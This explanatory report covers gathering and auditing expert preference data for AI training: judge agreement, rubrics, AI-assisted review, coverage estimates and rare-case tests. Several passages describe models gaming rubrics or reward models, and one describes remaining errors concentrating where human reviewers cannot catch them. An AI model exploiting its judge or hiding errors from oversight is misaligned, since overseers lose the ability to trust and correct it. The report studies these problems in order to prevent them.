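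This is a serious weakness because ordinary preference comparisons always use two responses to the same prompt. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs from different prompts, but its overall score of 60% implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs. Eighteen pairs are too few to show how large the problem is, but developers shouldn't assume that the 69% would carry over to preference comparisons.

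Showing the models examples of the researchers' verdicts helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to learn which techniques a particular researcher liked rather than how to judge a proposal. Fable 5 improved with more thinking, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the model could not search the web. With more time and better tools, both might do better, and the gap between them could grow or shrink.

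An unrelated graphic design dataset, also called TASTE, shows that training on expert verdicts can improve a judge. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited ten professional designers in two groups of five. For each prompt, a designer saw images from four generators and compared every pair on one of nine criteria, such as typography or colour harmony.

| Judge | Agreement with the majority of five designers |
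|---|---|
| Best of nine existing AI judges and scoring models | 55% at most |
| Small network trained on the designers' verdicts | 61.1% |
| A single designer | 74.1% |

Training closed about a third of the gap between the existing judges and a single designer. All six language models in the comparison had open weights, so the strongest commercial models might have started from a higher score.

The designers' work was also cheap for expert data. They spent about 145 hours in total, at roughly $90 an hour, and made 21,600 comparisons, which works out to about 60 cents per comparison. A developer can afford to train a judge at that price, whereas the AI safety researchers' pairs would have cost around $88 each.

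Designers agreed more on some criteria than on others. Their judgements of typography and spatial accuracy contained about twice as much consistent signal as their judgements of colour harmony, a difference that a single verdict on the whole image would have hidden. A developer could use an AI judge for typography and still ask designers about colour.

### Writing the criteria once

A rubric takes this separation further. An expert writes the criteria, and a model checks each response against them. Suppose a user writes that they haven't slept for days and that their neighbours are sending them signals through the television. This invented rubric has a maximum of 10 points:

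| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges the user to contact a doctor soon | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about sleep and safety | 3 | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges that the experience is frightening | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Agrees that the neighbours are sending signals | −8 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 7 | 2 |

A clinician who compared the two responses would presumably also choose A, but that choice couldn't be used directly to judge a third response. A model can apply the rubric to as many responses as needed. If the rubric takes half an hour to write, the clinician could have made about five comparisons in that time, at the earlier pace of ten an hour. The rubric also remains useful when a new model replaces the old one, as long as the rubric covers the new model's mistakes.

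OpenAI uses physicians' criteria in HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 260 physicians in 26 specialties have reviewed over 700,000 responses, or about 2,700 per physician. The company turns their feedback into rubrics and other criteria for measuring new models.

OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5 Instant with physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the model's responses higher than the human ones on every criterion, and found that the model's responses less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary information. The panel judged the responses directly, so this is better evidence than a high score on OpenAI's own rubrics. The comparison doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed, because OpenAI also credits general advances in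 its models and describes the rubrics as a way of measuring progress, not as training data. The conversations were chosen to be representative, so they probably included few rare emergencies.

Developers can also train on rubric scores. Baig and colleagues cite *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025), which applies reinforcement learning with rubrics to subjects where a program cannot check the answer. A rubric's flaws matter more in training than in testing, because the main model learns whatever earns points. It might learn to add a stock sentence for each criterion, which could produce replies like the safe but cold ones that one of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists considered failures. The model also loses no points for a harmful sentence that the expert did not anticipate.

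Applying the criteria also takes judgement. The HealthBench physicians sometimes disagreed about whether a response had met a criterion, and a model applying the same criterion will settle such cases in its own way every time. Rubric scores did worse than comparisons in the study of lawyers by Yang and colleagues. A developer should therefore have experts compare some pairs of rubric-scored responses. If they often prefer the lower-scoring one, the rubric omits something they care about or gives it too few points.

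### What comparisons cannot reveal

Despite these problems, rubrics can record how much better one response is than another, which a choice between A and B leaves out. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that this omission can harm training even with unlimited comparisons and reviewers who never make a mistake.

The difficulty arises when a model cannot tell situations apart and has to treat them the same way. In this example, adapted from theirs with invented numbers, a stressed user, a sad user and a user in immediate danger send similar messages. The table shows how good each kind of reply would be for each user.

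| User's situation | Practical advice | Emergency instructions | A question about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sad | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| In danger | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Asking a question is the best policy overall, but it is not the best reply to any single user. If experts compare every pair of replies for every user, practical advice wins four of its six comparisons, the question wins three and the emergency instructions win two. Ordinary training on these comparisons therefore favours practical advice, which is useless to the person in danger.

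A better algorithm can't fix this. Suppose the question were nearly worthless and scored 0.1 for every user. Practical advice would then be the best policy, but the experts would make exactly the same choices as before, so no method that uses only their comparisons can tell which policy is better.

Zhao and colleagues generalise this result. They describe a language model as a set of strategies learned in its initial training, and later training as deciding which strategy to use for each prompt. For any such model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some goal for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, that factor is about 10, ignoring constants.

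The theorem concerns the worst possible goal, so it doesn't imply that training on comparisons usually fails. Zhao and colleagues think the problem has done little harm to instruction following and safety training. They expect it to matter most for cautious strategies that are rarely the best choice but seldom fail, such as a model going back to check its reasoning. Asking a distressed user for more information seems similar, and physicians disagree about it more than about most other behaviours.

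Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers also need people to give scores with a fixed meaning. Recording how strong each preference is might partly do this. In the example, experts would call practical advice slightly better for two users and the question much better for the third. But this helps only if the developer uses the information in training and reviewers use the scale consistently. NVIDIA's two vendors may not have used it consistently.

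### Helping the reviewer judge

AI can also help an expert reach a verdict. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues compared three annotation setups. The reward model improved by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what a good response should contain. It improved by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI assistants, under rules that forbade them to leave the verdict to the AI.

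Help of this kind can also make people repeat the AI's mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined how this depends on what the reviewer sees. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Google's chatbot Gemini was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several crowdworkers was right 80.6%.

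The team ran the fact-checker up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the crowdworkers were more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave crowdworkers different parts of the fact-checker's output for the uncertain sentences. Showing only its search results and the passages it had selected worked best:

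| | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Reviewers with search results and selected passages | 79.3% | 64.0% |

When reviewers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% on sentences where the AI was right, but fell below that of unaided reviewers where it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also led people to rely on it too much. The combined system reached 91.3% when reviewers saw only the search results and passages.

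The selected passages no longer helped in a later round, when the crowdworkers had more practice and their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Experts may resemble these practised crowdworkers more than the beginners, so a developer should test whether assistance helps its own experts before making it standard.

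Later studies of other tasks have been less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini on subjects including science, long documents and deception. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions the AI was least certain about, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not become significantly better at catching the AI's mistakes.

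Jain has since left Google DeepMind for Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims to build better judges from people and AI together, with an initial grant of $11 million. Its first large study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,957 items, including plans by AI agents that might be unsafe and conversations in which a model might be lying. People alone were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but people and Claude were often right about different items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

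Much of that advantage disappeared when people had AI assistance. Without help, they were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, but this fell to 20.6% when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons for each. With another method, in which Gemini divided the task into steps and filled in most of the answers, the equivalent figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the problem. The comparison is observational, and other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

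The reviewers in all three studies were crowdworkers. Specialists might recognise bad suggestions that fooled the crowdworkers, but they also receive the questions on which suggestions are hardest to check. Until someone runs such a study with experts, the safest procedure is probably to record the expert's own verdict first, then show evidence without the AI's opinion and let the expert revise. Keeping both verdicts would show how often the assistance changed experts' minds, and having other experts check a sample would show whether the changes were improvements.

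### Mistakes that neither the judge nor the expert sees

Sending experts only the cases that an AI judge finds uncertain has the same weakness as choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty, because nobody checks the confident mistakes. The figures that Jain and colleagues report make it possible to work out how common these were in their study:

| AI's confidence | Who decides | Sentences | Mistakes by the AI |
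|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | People | 280 | About 111 |
| Above 62% | The AI | 1,638 | About 125 |

The AI was much more reliable when it was confident, but more than half of its mistakes were still among the cases people never saw. Shi and colleagues warn of the same problem and recommend testing new forms of assistance specifically on confidently wrong answers.

Training can make such mistakes more common. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that when developers train AI systems to win human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. They also argue that AI systems with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, so a second AI judge may miss what the first one missed. Their paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, is about AI systems that do safety research, but the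 reasoning also applies to preference data. If a judge consistently overlooks replies that subtly confirm a delusion, the main model can earn high scores by writing more of them.

Periodic expert audits are the most direct remedy. The developer draws a random sample of the AI judge's confident labels, and experts judge the same pairs without seeing its verdicts. At the error rate in the table, 200 confident labels would contain about 15 mistakes. The developer can then use the experts' reasons to improve the guidelines or the rubric, and can find similar pairs and relabel them, much as the Skywork team did after each round of tests on its gold set.

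Because a random sample of this size will often miss rare cases, the audit also needs a minimum number of labels from each type of case in the taxonomy. If experts check 30 labels of one type and find no mistakes, the true error rate for that type could still plausibly be as high as 10%. To rule out a rate above 1%, they would need to check about 300 labels and find no mistakes.

Some of the audit should also cover the current model's highest-scoring responses, because those are where it is most likely to be exploiting the judge. This part has to be repeated after each round of training, since the model may have learned to exploit a new weakness in the judge.

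On hard cases, a disagreement between the expert and the AI judge doesn't prove that the judge is wrong. At least two experts should label each of these pairs, so that the developer can compare how often the judge agrees with an expert and how often the experts agree with each other. If the rates are 70% and 77%, the judge is nearly as close to an expert as another expert is. The developer should stop using the judge's labels for that type of case if the rates are 50% and 77%. An audit cannot reveal mistakes that the experts also miss, and it can only sample from pairs the developer has already collected.

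## Measuring which cases the collected data leave out

A developer has to measure coverage to find kinds of case that never entered the data, because an audit of the collected pairs would miss them. Researchers use "coverage" in two senses. It can mean that the data include the kinds of situation the model will encounter, or that the compared responses resemble what the current model writes. Coverage can be good in one sense and poor in the other. For example, a developer may have 500 expert comparisons on delusions, all between replies from a model it has since retired.

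### When the compared responses are out of date

In the theory of preference learning, coverage has a precise definition. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare two probabilities for each possible response to a prompt:

coverage ratio = probability that the trained model writes the response / probability that the model behind the comparisons would have written it.

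What matters is the largest ratio over all prompts and responses. In this invented example, an older and a newer model reply to users who describe a delusion, and each kind of reply counts as a single response:

| Reply | Older model | Newer model | Ratio | Expected number in 1,000 older replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly agrees with the delusion | 20% | 1% | 0.05 | 200 |
| Gently questions it | 79.9% | 79% | 0.99 | 799 |
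| Praises the user's insight and changes the subject | 0.1% | 20% | 200 | 1 |

Five hundred comparisons of the older model's replies contain 1,000 replies. About one of those 1,000 is of a kind that makes up a fifth of the newer model's replies.

Song and colleagues prove that direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model, can fail badly unless the ratio is limited for every model that training could produce. Training with a separate reward model needs the ratio to be limited only for models close to the starting one, because the penalty for moving away from that model keeps the main model close to it. Out-of-date comparisons are therefore riskier for developers who don't use a separate reward model.

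*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model can become inaccurate during the main model's training even if it learned from unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses, so collecting more of these comparisons doesn't solve the problem. A reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, so it is most accurate on the kinds of response it saw most often. As the main model changes, it produces more responses that the reward model scores less accurately, and scores keep rising while quality stalls or falls.

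Ackermann and colleagues partly correct for this without new labels by weighting each comparison by the product of its two responses' ratios. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. In the example above, however, a comparison between gentle questioning and praise would have a weight of about 198 (0.99 × 200). The reward model would then depend heavily on one expert's verdict on one pair, so collecting new comparisons would be much safer.

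*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calculates, for a simplified setting, how much collecting a new batch of comparisons after each model update can reduce the total needed. Each batch brings the model closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative. To reach an error of ε, this method needs a number of comparisons proportional to ln(1/ε), whereas a method limited to the starting model's responses needs a number proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. For an error of 0.1, these factors are 2.3 and 100.

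*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and the team retrained its reward model as new batches of these choices arrived in late 2024. The table shows how often each version of the reward model agreed with the annotators, where guessing would give 50%.

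| Latest batch in the reward model's training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points within a month. When annotators chatted with the characters live instead of reading finished conversations, its accuracy on later batches was no better than chance. Out-of-date responses may not fully explain the drop, because users' messages may have changed along with the chatbot. Judgements of what is engaging may also go out of date faster than judgements of what is clinically safe. The older comparisons were still useful, since each new version of the reward model did about as well on the old batches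 as before.

Training a model on comparisons of another model's responses sometimes works better than training it on comparisons of its own. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), Mistral-Base, which had no instruction training, improved more with pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B than with its own. But two models from Meta and Google that already had instruction training did better with their own pairs. *CroCo* (2026) also found much smaller gains from another model's responses. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model that learned from the trained model's own responses led to a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for one that learned from the better responses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining the two raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not improve the HealthBench score. A stronger model's responses seem most useful early in training, and expert comparisons usually come later.

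A standard test may not reveal the mismatch. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models built from a different model line than the model being trained, or trained on different kinds of prompts, scored well on its benchmark but produced weaker models in reinforcement learning. A developer can check more directly by having experts judge a few hundred pairs of responses from the current model and measuring how often the reward model agrees. If agreement is much lower than on older pairs, the developer can keep the rare prompts, which were hard to find, and pay experts to compare new responses to them.

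### Counting comparisons in a taxonomy grid

To check whether the kinds of situation are present, a developer can turn its taxonomy into a grid, with one cell for each combination of, say, topic, severity and language, and count the comparisons in each cell. It then sets a minimum per cell and gives each cell a weight for the harm that a bad response could do:

harm-weighted coverage = total weight of cells that reach the minimum / total weight of all cells.

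Here is an example with invented numbers and a minimum of 20:

| Situation | Comparisons | Harm weight | Reaches the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress at work | 900 | 1 | Yes |
| Grief | 400 | 2 | Yes |
| Explicit suicidal intent | 150 | 10 | Yes |
| Indirect hints of suicidal intent | 12 | 10 | No |
| Delusion that grows over a long conversation | 0 | 7 | No |

Three of the five cells reach the minimum, but they carry only 13 of the 30 points of weight, so harm-weighted coverage is 43%. The weights are a matter of judgement. Experts should set them before seeing the counts, so that nobody is tempted to give the empty cells a low weight.

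Someone then has to find out why each empty cell is empty. Some combinations are impossible. For example, a delusion that grows over many turns can't occur in the first message of a conversation. For other cells, real cases exist, but the screening classifier misses them, a filter removes them, or no available expert can judge them. Only the last problem requires recruiting more experts.

Large datasets can also lack examples of some categories. *Jev-Guard* (2026) trained a model to check AI agents' actions against written policies using 377,930 audit records, yet 172 of the category entries in its policy tree had no positive example. Targeted collection can fill only some of these gaps. For *StepSafe* (2026), which trains models to stop agents before they do something unsafe, testers provoked 512 additional unsafe examples. The share involving failures to respond to an incident more than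 tripled, but environmental harm and faulty governing instructions remained almost absent.

Public preference datasets also differ in what they contain, so one may fill another's gaps. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are mostly about facts, while the Community Alignment dataset has more about morality, relationships and how users see themselves. Chatbot Arena has far more users who are not open to changing their minds, so it would be a better place to look for people with fixed false beliefs.

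When software can generate and check the examples, a developer can stop once every cell has a minimum number of them. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which creates tasks for agents that operate computers, generates tasks until every cell exceeds its minimum and requires at least 1,000 verified tasks for each application. A developer that relies on a few hundred clinicians can't set such a high minimum, and would probably need to merge cells or accept lower minimums where the harm weight is small.

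Measured coverage depends on the size of the grid's cells. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (2026) maps 29 tests of AI agents onto a grid built from the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each test prompt to the tasks it resembled, and a task counted as covered if it had at least five prompts. The tests cover 924 tasks, or 5%, but 208 occupations, or 23%, have at least one covered task. The occupation figure is higher because one covered task is enough for an occupation to count. A developer that reports how many topics its comparisons cover can likewise make its coverage look more complete than it is.

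The tests on Mercor's map cover 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but only 12 of the 89 occupations for healthcare practitioners. The map covers benchmarks rather than preference data, and Mercor sells expert work, so it benefits when customers see gaps. Mercor acknowledges that its list of tests is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is.

A full cell may still contain poor material. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) lists harm categories missing in particular languages, as well as data described as native-written but machine-translated from English. Such translations would fill a cell for Portuguese without showing how Portuguese speakers hint at distress.

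Adding examples to a weak cell doesn't always help. Zhang (2026), in *C-Instrument*, used a grid of harm topics and ways of asking to train a safety filter. Adding 187 untargeted privacy examples left accuracy on that topic at 73.3%. Accuracy rose to 80% after Zhang aimed new examples at the filter's mistakes, such as treating facts about fictional characters as private. Counting comparisons can therefore identify empty cells, but it can't show whether the model has learned enough from the full ones.

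Zhang adds a row to the grid when a gap doesn't fit any existing topic. Someone has to notice the gap first, because the grid only includes types of situation that people have listed. Statistical methods can estimate how much is missing from the list, but they can't identify what is missing.

### Estimating the share of cases that belong to unseen types

The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, uses the number of types that appear exactly once in a random sample:

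share of new cases that belong to unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once / cases in the sample.

Suppose experts sort 1,000 randomly chosen cases into types, adding new types as needed, and 40 types appear only once. About 4% of new cases should belong to types missing from the sample, so the experts can expect to find a new type after about 25 more cases. Intuitively, a type seen only once was nearly missed, so if there are many such types, others were probably missed altogether.

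Böhme (2018) applied this method to software testing in *STADS*. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs. Each distinct behaviour of the tested program counts as a type, much as ecologists count species in a forest. In tests on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, Böhme found that the estimates had reasonably low bias.

The accuracy depends on the sample size. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n for n cases, which puts the typical error for 1,000 cases at no more than about 3 percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimate to analyse false answers, quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the types are. With probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

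1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points, so the guarantee is consistent with a true share as high as 20%. With 100,000 cases, the margin falls to 1.6 points.

The estimate also relies on several assumptions that are easy to break when collecting preference data:

- **The sample is random.** If experts have been searching for unusual cases, the types they saw once reflect the search and not ordinary use.
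- **The sampling method can reach every type.** A sample of messages that a classifier flagged gives an estimate for flagged messages only.
- **Cases are independent.** Ten messages from one user can make a very rare type look common, so it is safer to count one case per user.
- **Experts sort cases consistently.** Putting every odd case under "other" removes the types seen once and lowers the estimate, while splitting types more finely raises it.

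*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if software testing has exposed no error, the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot, which may respond well to one case of a known type and badly to the next.

A developer may also want to know how many new types a larger sample would reveal. If f₁ types appeared once, f₂ twice and f₃ three times, a further sample t times as large as the original should reveal about

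f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

new types. With invented counts of 40, 15 and 6, and no types seen more often, doubling the sample (t = 1) should reveal about 31. But for a further sample ten times as large, the formula gives 4,900, and one more type in the third group would raise this by 1,000. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, therefore use a version that shrinks the later terms. They repeatedly asked language models to name mathematical theorems, removed invented ones and merged duplicates. OpenAI's GPT-4o named 702 real theorems, and the method estimated that it knew 1,189.

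### Comparing what two teams found

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of types, including those nobody has found. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. Suppose two teams search separately for types of risky conversation. One finds 60 types, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists:

estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

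The second team found 30 of the first team's 60 types, or half. If it also found half of all types, then the total is twice its 50, or 100. Together, the teams found 80 types (60 + 50 − 30), so 20 would remain unfound.

This assumes that finding a type doesn't make one team any more likely to find it if the other did. Teams of people with similar training tend to notice and miss the same things, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose that 100 types really exist, half obvious and half subtle, and each team finds 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. The expected results are:

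| | Obvious types | Subtle types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Each team finds | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Both teams find | 40.5 | 2 | 42.5 |
| Neither team finds | 0.5 | 32 | 32.5 |

The formula gives a total of about 71 types (55 × 55 / 42.5). That would leave fewer than four unfound, but the real number is about 32. If there were 50 more types that arose only in a language neither team could read, the estimate would still be 71. If the teams divide the topics between them, the formula overestimates the total because their lists overlap too little.

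Theodoro (2026) tested the method in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* by estimating how many actions by AI agents were missing from several incomplete logs, in an experiment where the true number was known. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems, and counting them as failures would lower the rate to 90%.

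Two of the records were logs of the agents' actions, and the result depended on also having a different kind of record, which showed the state of the system afterwards. Without it, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. In a separate simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before, so the result gave no sign of the problem.

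For a taxonomy, this suggests using lists from very different sources, such as types that clinicians know from practice and types found by grouping real conversations. Someone also has to decide which entries on the two lists describe the same type. If one team writes "coded references to self-harm" and the other writes "private slang" for the same type, failing to match them would raise the estimate.

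Theodoro cites earlier uses of capture-recapture in software inspection and in security audits of language models. Another use, which counted labelling errors with AI judges, produced intervals too wide to be more useful than a simple count. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) used related estimators to assess generated text. None of these studies concerns preference data, and nobody appears to have published a test of either Good-Turing or capture-recapture on expert comparisons. Until someone does, a developer should treat a high estimate of what is missing as a reason to keep looking, and a low one as only weak evidence that its taxonomy is complete.

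### Following known cases through the pipeline

A type can be in the taxonomy and common enough to find, and still disappear before training. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, divide collection into four stages: collecting prompts, generating responses, filtering them and having people label them. A developer can measure the losses by planting known cases at the start and recording how many survive each stage. In this invented example, it plants 200:

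| Stage | Cases left | Share that survived the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted among ordinary messages | 200 | |
| Screening classifier flags the case | 160 | 80% |
| Privacy and content filters keep it | 120 | 75% |
| The model writes two usable, different responses | 90 | 75% |
| The pair remains after experts judge it and the developer removes disputes | 63 | 70% |

No stage loses more than 30% of the cases it receives, but only 31.5% of the original cases reach the training data. With 200 cases, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The developer should also look at the losses by type. If all ten planted cases about self-harm are lost at the content filter, a rule is probably removing them, as NVIDIA's guidelines did with questions about suicide.

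Staff and reviewers should not know which cases are planted, or they may handle them more carefully. The planted cases also need to resemble real ones. Cases that experts write tend to be too clear, so they are dropped less often than real ones. Real conversations are better, but any that the screening classifier originally found will pass it again, so the classifier will seem to miss fewer cases than it does. Cases from user complaints or clinicians' reports avoid this problem. The developer should tag planted cases so it can exclude them from its prevalence estimates.

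Some projects publish similar counts for their ordinary data. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) started with 481 pairs and used written rules to decide which response was better. It excluded 11 pairs because the responses tied and five because at least one response had no applicable rule. About 97% of the pairs remained, but 11 prompts had no pairs left, so the data no longer covered anything specific to those prompts. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which generates multilingual safety data from templates, the early stages kept over 99% of candidates. Most losses came later, among the harmless examples and those adapted to local cultures, so a developer that checked only the early stages would have missed them.

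*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses the term "drop set" for harmful prompts for which the pipeline fails to produce an acceptable refusal. The model most needs training on these prompts, so the developer should read them as well as count them.

### Checking messages that the classifier did not flag

The largest losses may be at the screening stage, where they are also hardest to detect. In the earlier screening example, the classifier missed 100 real cases among about ten million unflagged messages. If experts read 1,000 of those messages at random, they would have a 99% chance of finding no real cases. That chance would be nearly the same if the classifier had missed only 50, so the sample would not show how many cases were missed.

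Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much such a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, compares a failure rate p with a lower rate rp. After n independent checks without a failure, the odds in favour of the higher rate should be multiplied by

((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ.

In Kaur's example, finding no failures in 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 44% chance. For the 1,000 unflagged messages, with miss rates of one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the factor is 0.995, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 49.9%. Halving the odds would take about 139,000 clean messages, or more than 1,100 hours of reading at 30 seconds each.

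Experts can find more missed cases by reading unflagged messages that the classifier scored just below its threshold. If half of the 100 misses are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages, a random 1,000 of those should contain 0.5 cases on average, which is 50 times as many as before. But this sample gives no information about the other 50 misses, which the classifier scored far below its threshold.

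Another way to estimate how many cases the classifier misses is to test it on real cases found independently, for example through complaints, clinicians or a second classifier with a different design. Suppose the original classifier flagged 54 of 60 such cases. Its estimated recall is 90%, so the 900 real cases it flagged imply about 1,000 in total. This is capture-recapture applied to cases instead of types, and it has the same weakness. If people mostly report obvious cases, which the classifier also finds easily, the true recall is lower than the estimate. With only 60 cases, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so even without that bias the total could plausibly be from 920 to 1,100. Experts can also work out why the classifier overlooked the six missed cases and search the unflagged messages for others like them.

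## Testing the trained model on rare cases

Good coverage in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model has learned to handle rare cases, and an overall test score is unlikely to show whether it has. Suppose a reward model picks the better response 95% of the time on common cases and 55% of the time on cases that make up 0.1% of use. Its average score is

0.999 × 95% + 0.001 × 55% = 94.96%.

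If the model were wrong on every rare case, it would still score 94.9% overall. A developer would need more than a million test pairs to detect a shortfall of 0.04 percentage points in that average. A separate test of 200 rare pairs has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is easily small enough to tell 55% from 95%.

### When the average and the rare cases diverge

Tests of medical triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, show how little an average can reveal. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 descriptions of psychiatric cases, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. In four model lines they could compare a newer version with an older one:

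| Model line | Change in overall accuracy (percentage points) | Change in share of emergencies recognised (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | −5.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemini Pro | +25.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| Grok | +6.8 | +4.2 |

A change of 3.6 points is one emergency out of 28, so the changes in the last column could easily be due to chance. Still, someone who saw only Gemini Pro's large overall gain might assume that it had also improved on emergencies.

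An average also depends on the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy across six models but warns that half of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care. A model that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% on that test and close to zero on a typical day's questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of 150 responses, but in 8% of the 50 high-risk cases.

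### Clinicians' verdicts on GPT-5

In a held-out expert test, experts judge the model's responses to cases that the developer kept out of training. Ideally, none of these experts supplied training data, because otherwise the test may partly measure how well the model learned their personal standards.

OpenAI published an expert test of this general kind in October 2025, when it updated GPT-5 to handle distressed users better. Clinicians from its network reviewed responses to difficult conversations and compared how often the new GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o gave undesired responses. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these clinicians had also written training examples. It also ran an automated test that scored the new GPT-5 and the August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations in each category.

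| Topic | Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Responses reviewed by clinicians | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 630 | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 | 50% | 97% |

The automated scores show a much larger improvement. On the first topic, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while the clinicians found a reduction of 39%. The baselines are different, so this gap doesn't mean that the automated test exaggerated the improvement by a factor of two. If GPT-4o had failed about 13% of the automated test, the new model's 8% would also have been a reduction of about 39%.

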